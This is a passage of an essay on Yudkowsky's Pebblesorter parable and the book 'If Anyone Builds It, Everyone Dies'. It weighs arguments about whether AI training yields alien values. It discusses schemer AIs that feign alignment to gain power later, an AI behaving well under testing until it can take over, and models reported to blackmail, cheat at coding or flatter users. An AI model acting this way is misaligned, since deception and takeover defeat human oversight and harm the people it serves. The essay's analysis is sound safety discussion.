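A third wrote a sequel in which the plan succeeds. The AI does exactly what Pebblesorters value, and the last survivor, a Heap Relativist, watches the AI turn the survivor's own body into part of a heap of 300,007 pebbles. One commenter observed that Pebblesorters value only things that are not Pebblesorters, whereas humans value humans, among other things. A Pebblesorter might think the sequel has a happy ending, so the species is a poor model for people who hope to survive building an AI that shares their values.

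### From heaps to nests

A Finnish book on technology reprinted the story in translation, and in January 2023 Rational Animations released *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps: The Animation*, which is narrated with a word-for-word reading of it. *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, a short post of February 2026 on the web forum LessWrong, questions whether a sentient being could have one fixed ultimate value. Its author thinks that what we value keeps changing and that only the act of valuing is constant. The post gives little argument for this, and the claim doesn't affect the story's lesson, because a machine could pursue a fixed goal without being sentient.

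Yudkowsky and Soares do not mention the Pebblesorters in the dialogue on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website or on the site's Chapter 5 page, but the parable clearly resembles the 2008 story, including in its use of primes. The *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread*, which a reader started ten days after the book came out, attributes the parable to Yudkowsky in particular. One of Girl-Bird's opinions also goes back to August 2008, when Yudkowsky guessed that compassion might be fairly common among evolved species and laughter much rarer.

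The retelling is smaller in scale. Yudkowsky gave the Pebblesorters three thousand years of history, a nuclear war and rival schools of philosophy, while the later parable is largely a conversation between two birds. Neither bird in the website's dialogue gets a number wrong, so it has nothing like the long correction of Biko's mistake. But the birds are more like us, because they care about jokes and friendship as well as nests. An AI that shared all their values would have reasons to keep them alive, which the Pebblesorters' AI would lack.

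Nobody in the 2008 story states the lesson, so readers have to notice the majority's mistake themselves. This is probably why some found it so memorable, but it also let readers reach very different conclusions. One commenter reasoned that human goals might be as parochial as heaps of pebbles, and that we should therefore build AI as quickly as possible and let it replace us. The retelling with birds is less open to such different readings, because Girl-Bird explains her view at length and Boy-Bird raises the objections a doubtful reader would have.

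The retelling is less clear than the 2008 story about whom the aliens represent. The Pebblesorters are building an AI and misjudging it, so they clearly stand for humans. The book brings in AI only after the parable has ended, which makes it easier to mistakenly think the birds represent AI, as Johnson did.

The main target has changed too. Yudkowsky aimed the 2008 story at the belief that intelligence leads to the right values. In the retelling, Boy-Bird holds a gentler version of that belief, and the website lists a similar hope about AI among the questions the book answers. But the passage right after the parable is about how rare any one set of values is likely to be.

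This claim is harder to establish. Yudkowsky could refute the Pebblesorters' majority with one example of a clever mind that could recognise a correct heap and not care about it, and any reader is such an example. To show that most alien species or most AIs would lack a particular value, he and Soares also need to know something about how those minds come into being and how often that process produces the value.

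## Does the lesson about nests carry over to AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares move from nests to machines in two short paragraphs on page 82. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A mind with enough power over the world will arrange it to suit its own preferences.
2. Such a mind could have any of a great many sets of preferences, and very few of them involve keeping a large prime number of stones at home.
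3. So most alien species would not fill their homes with prime numbers of stones. Predicting this is as safe as predicting that your next lottery ticket will lose.
4. Very few sets of preferences would lead a powerful AI to build a future full of happy, free people.
5. An AI made by anything like current methods will not start out with preferences much like ours.
6. So most powerful AIs made this way would not build that future.

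Few readers will disagree with the part about aliens. The part about AI depends on the claim that current methods won't produce preferences like ours. The book states this claim on page 82 without arguing for it there, because chapter 4 was supposed to establish it.

The lottery comparison does help explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can say that nobody can predict what an AI will want, yet confidently predict that we won't like it. *IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the arguments for and against the book, points out that a lottery player is in the same position. If a ticket has six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so the player can be almost certain of losing without knowing which ticket will win.

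### Many possibilities, unequal chances

Soon after the book came out, a reader on LessWrong objected that this was only a counting argument, which treats an outcome as unlikely because it is one of very many possible ones. The reader agreed that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but thought this wasn't enough to show that developers will miss. Another reader said that AI developers don't pick at random from the space of possible minds.

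Suppose an AI could end up with any of 1,000 sets of values, and only one of them is good for us. If all the sets are equally likely, the AI gets the good one 0.1 percent of the time. Now suppose training puts half the probability on the good set and spreads the other half over the remaining 999. The AI then turns out well 50 percent of the time, although there are still 999 ways for it to turn out badly.

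The number of bad sets still matters a little. For the good set to have a 50 percent chance, training has to make it 999 times as likely as the average bad one, or a million times as likely if there are a million bad sets. Training could also do worse than a blind draw if it happened to favor bad sets.

This dispute is older than the book. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on "schemers", AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can gain power later. He observed that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. He argued that, other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) was a reply to Carlsmith.

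Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Networks do learn to answer addition problems they haven't seen. In one experiment Belrose and Pope cite, researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of rules that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules get nearly every other problem wrong. Counting rules would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples without learning to add.

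The bad networks can be built. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training tends to miss these networks, even though many of them were close neighbours of the networks it finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome an equal chance if we know no reason to favor any. The rule works for dice and lottery machines because people build them to make every outcome equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later essay, illustrates the trouble with the rule using an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The problem is to find the chance that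 the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

- If you pick the line's two ends at random on the edge, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats the possibilities evenly, and the question doesn't specify which one to use. Counting an AI's possible goals raises a similar problem, because counting the possible settings of its weights could give a different answer.

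### Replies to Belrose and Pope

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he put more trust in a looser version of his argument. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answered that there are also many ways to memorise examples without learning the rule, and that machine learning researchers who worried about this for years turned out to be wrong.

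One commenter thought this was unfair to the researchers, because memorisation had been a real problem and people worked hard to find techniques that avoid it. Nobody has yet found techniques that would reliably prevent scheming, so we may be where those researchers were before they solved their problem. If so, the commenter added, it matters a great deal whether we get more than one try.

A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that friendly minds are rare under almost any way of counting, unless you build in a preference for them. The essay's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution easily produces legs. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, and the commenter agreed that the main task is to find out what training does. Using made-up numbers, the commenter started with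 a chance of friendliness far below one in a trillion, and guessed that training on human text might raise it to about 20 percent and further training to perhaps 50 percent.

The addition example also leaves out a difficulty that matters for values, which is that training examples can fit more than one rule. With addition, everyone agrees on the rule, and new problems follow the same rule as the old ones. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. It had learned a general rule that fit its training as well as the one the researchers wanted. Placing the coin at random during training helps the AI learn to go for the coin. Developers who notice that two rules fit their data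 can often separate them, so the worry is mostly about the cases they don't notice.

### What the authors think training favors

In their account of the orthogonality thesis on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, so they don't claim that training picks preferences at random. They refer the reader to chapter 4, which they summarise as arguing that the only preferences gradient descent (the automatic adjustment of a model's weights) makes especially easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones".

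In the example with 1,000 sets of values, Yudkowsky and Soares would say that training tends to produce one of the 999. This is a fair answer to the objection that they merely count possibilities. But it means that their prediction about AI is only as well supported as the argument in chapter 4, and the lottery ticket comparison adds no further support.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs, makes the same case without appealing to evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He argues that selecting a mind for success tends to produce many separate drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. Today's models, he says, show signs of this, and developers patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. For example, they may work hard to make a model behave as intended, only for it to misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

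Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think chapter 4 is wrong to compare gradient descent to evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in the network. To them, gradient descent looks more like a person's upbringing. Someone raised among people who all consider it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to agree, so "you do get what you train for".

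They also look at the website's evidence that AIs have alien drives, such as models that blackmailed people, cheated at coding or flattered users. They say this behavior is bad but recognizably human. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), similarly notes that developers train the most capable models on text written by people, which is full of human values.

The visitors in the parable who leave nine stones in their nests evolved on another planet and never heard of the birds. An AI is more like a visitor who has read everything the birds ever wrote about nests and has then been rewarded by them for years for behaving well. That difference is important, though such a visitor might still not care about thirteen. But human motives are not automatically safe. One commenter on the Mechanize essay thought that a superintelligent *human* would also be very dangerous, because that person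 would have preferences other people don't share.

### Breeders and evolution

MacAskill objects that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make something that will still pursue their goals in a new environment. They can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trip it up. They can also shape its behavior in fine detail, partly inspect what happens inside it, and train it away from seeking power.

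The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. He thought humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably be friendly and obedient across the range of things humans do now. With careful breeders, this might fail only at abilities far beyond ours. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, whom a commenter quotes under a repost of Hanson's review, makes a similar point with dogs. Most breeds are gentle because people decided which dogs would have puppies, and people still decide which AIs to release.

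A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving a personal view, answered with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see, but they are very easy for us to see because human eyesight played no part in the process. Similarly, AI developers may get the traits they select for, along with startling results in any respect they didn't think to check. The staff member also mentioned pugs, which people bred for their looks and which struggle to breathe.

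The pug is a good example for both sides. Its breeders got the flat face they wanted, so deliberate selection works. They also got breathing trouble, which in this case anyone could hear. Breeders who dislike a defect can choose different parents for the next litter, provided the dogs can't prevent it.

The hardest thing to check may be how an AI would act if it really could take over. One commenter compared this to testing a rebellious general by giving him one battalion at a time, since he can behave well until he has enough of them to rebel. Staging a fake opportunity might not work either, because a clever enough AI might not believe in it. Christiano expects breeding to work well at human levels of ability but allows that it might fail well above them, so his estimate doesn't settle the question. Bensinger accepts that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but thinks those tools are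 very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence as soon as they can.

### Hanson's descendants

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson argues that the book proves too much, because its reasoning also applies to our descendants. They too will change through selection and training, and we can't predict what they will want. If we divide them into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", Hanson says, the book's reasoning implies that "they" will have strange desires and kill "us". He says it would follow that we ought to stop any large group of changed descendants from ever existing, a conclusion almost nobody accepts about their great-grandchildren.

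Some people told him that AIs would change faster. He answered that human culture also changes quickly, and that he saw no reason to focus on clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience. He also doubts that joy is rare among minds, that past training tells us nothing about later behavior, and that we can influence AIs only at the beginning.

Our descendants inherit human brains, and people with human values raise them, so they start out close to us and then drift. Hanson passes over this quickly in his review. It is a good reason to worry less about great-grandchildren than about a mind drawn from the whole space of possible minds. But it supports the book's argument only if AIs don't also start out fairly close to us, and people like Barnett think that training on human writing makes them start out close.

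In the comments on the repost, Falk Lieder argued that even the taste for ice cream was predictable, because an animal with limited brainpower needs simple detectors for things like nourishing food, and something new that sets off the detector will fool it. If we can foresee such mistakes in AIs, we may be able to prevent some of them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. We can infer from Lieder's account that a mind will probably pick up some stray tastes, but we often can't predict which ones.

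### Could they spare a little?

Boy-Bird also argues that the aliens will be enormously rich by the time they travel among the stars, so putting a correct number of stones in a nest would take almost none of their wealth. Caring about nests even slightly would be enough to make them do it. He asks whether they are so obsessed with their main goals that they can't spare a tiny bit.

Girl-Bird replies that he has misunderstood her. She means that the aliens don't value correct nests ("this wouldn't be a priority for them at all"), not that they value them slightly and are too stubborn to make the effort. The small effort required would matter only if the aliens wanted correct nests at least a little.

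People have a similar dispute about AI. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest might leave us our share and lose very little. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book gives no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might suit our aims better. A commenter answered that people have endangered more than half of primate species, mostly as a side effect of wanting timber and farmland.

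In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the same atoms could make far more symmetrical objects. Even an AI with an odd idea of symmetry that ranked humans highly would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies with few resources than to let everyone live freely. Farmers who wanted eggs did something like this to chickens. Some farms now treat chickens better, but only because some people care about the chickens themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that for an AI to keep us alive and well, "it has to care about ..."

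This makes the target larger than it was on page 82. An AI would need something close to our values to build a future full of happy, free people, but only a slight concern for us to spare us. If 50 of the 1,000 sets of values included such a concern, choosing one at random would spare us 5 percent of the time, and training on human writing might make the odds much better. Girl-Bird's reply is convincing about aliens who have never heard of nests, but less convincing about a machine whose makers have rewarded it for helping people, because some trace of concern could easily survive.

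The concern would have to be the right kind, however. An AI that mildly wanted humans to exist could keep us in a zoo, and one that mildly wanted human approval could do something worse. We would want the AI to care a little about what *we* want, which is a narrower target than caring about us in some way.

### Parables and evidence

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use stories where they should have used data. They count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens in chapter 4 and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI called Mink, but find almost no research on real models. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about another imaginary AI. The critics call the method closer to theology than science because nobody can test it.

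MacAskill, who also disliked the parables, told Bensinger that he had expected the book to give the strongest version of its authors' arguments but found them worse than he expected. Collier notes that chapter 5 treats its conclusion as almost too obvious to defend, and answers only objections that people had already raised by 2008.

Transformer's reviewer likes the parables more, finding them "often effective at conveying the point", though needlessly self-referential. The reviewer wishes that Yudkowsky and Soares had drawn more on the growing number of experiments that bear out many of their concerns. If the experiments do bear them out, Yudkowsky and Soares had better evidence available than they used in the book, and some of it is on their website.

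One commenter defended Yudkowsky and Soares against the Mechanize essay, arguing that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, so it is reasonable to reason about them from general principles. That is true, but a parable needs checking even more than an abstract argument does, because its author decides the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares could have written about aliens who arrived already loving prime numbers, and the story would have been just as consistent.

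A parable can show that a situation is possible, which is enough to answer someone who says it is not. A clever visitor who understands primes and doesn't care about nests makes sense, so an AI could understand kindness without being kind. A parable can also suggest what to look for. If training leaves a mind with preferences nobody intended, researchers should be able to find cases where those preferences and the intended ones lead to different behavior, as they did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. They have to study the models themselves to learn how often this happens and how bad it is.
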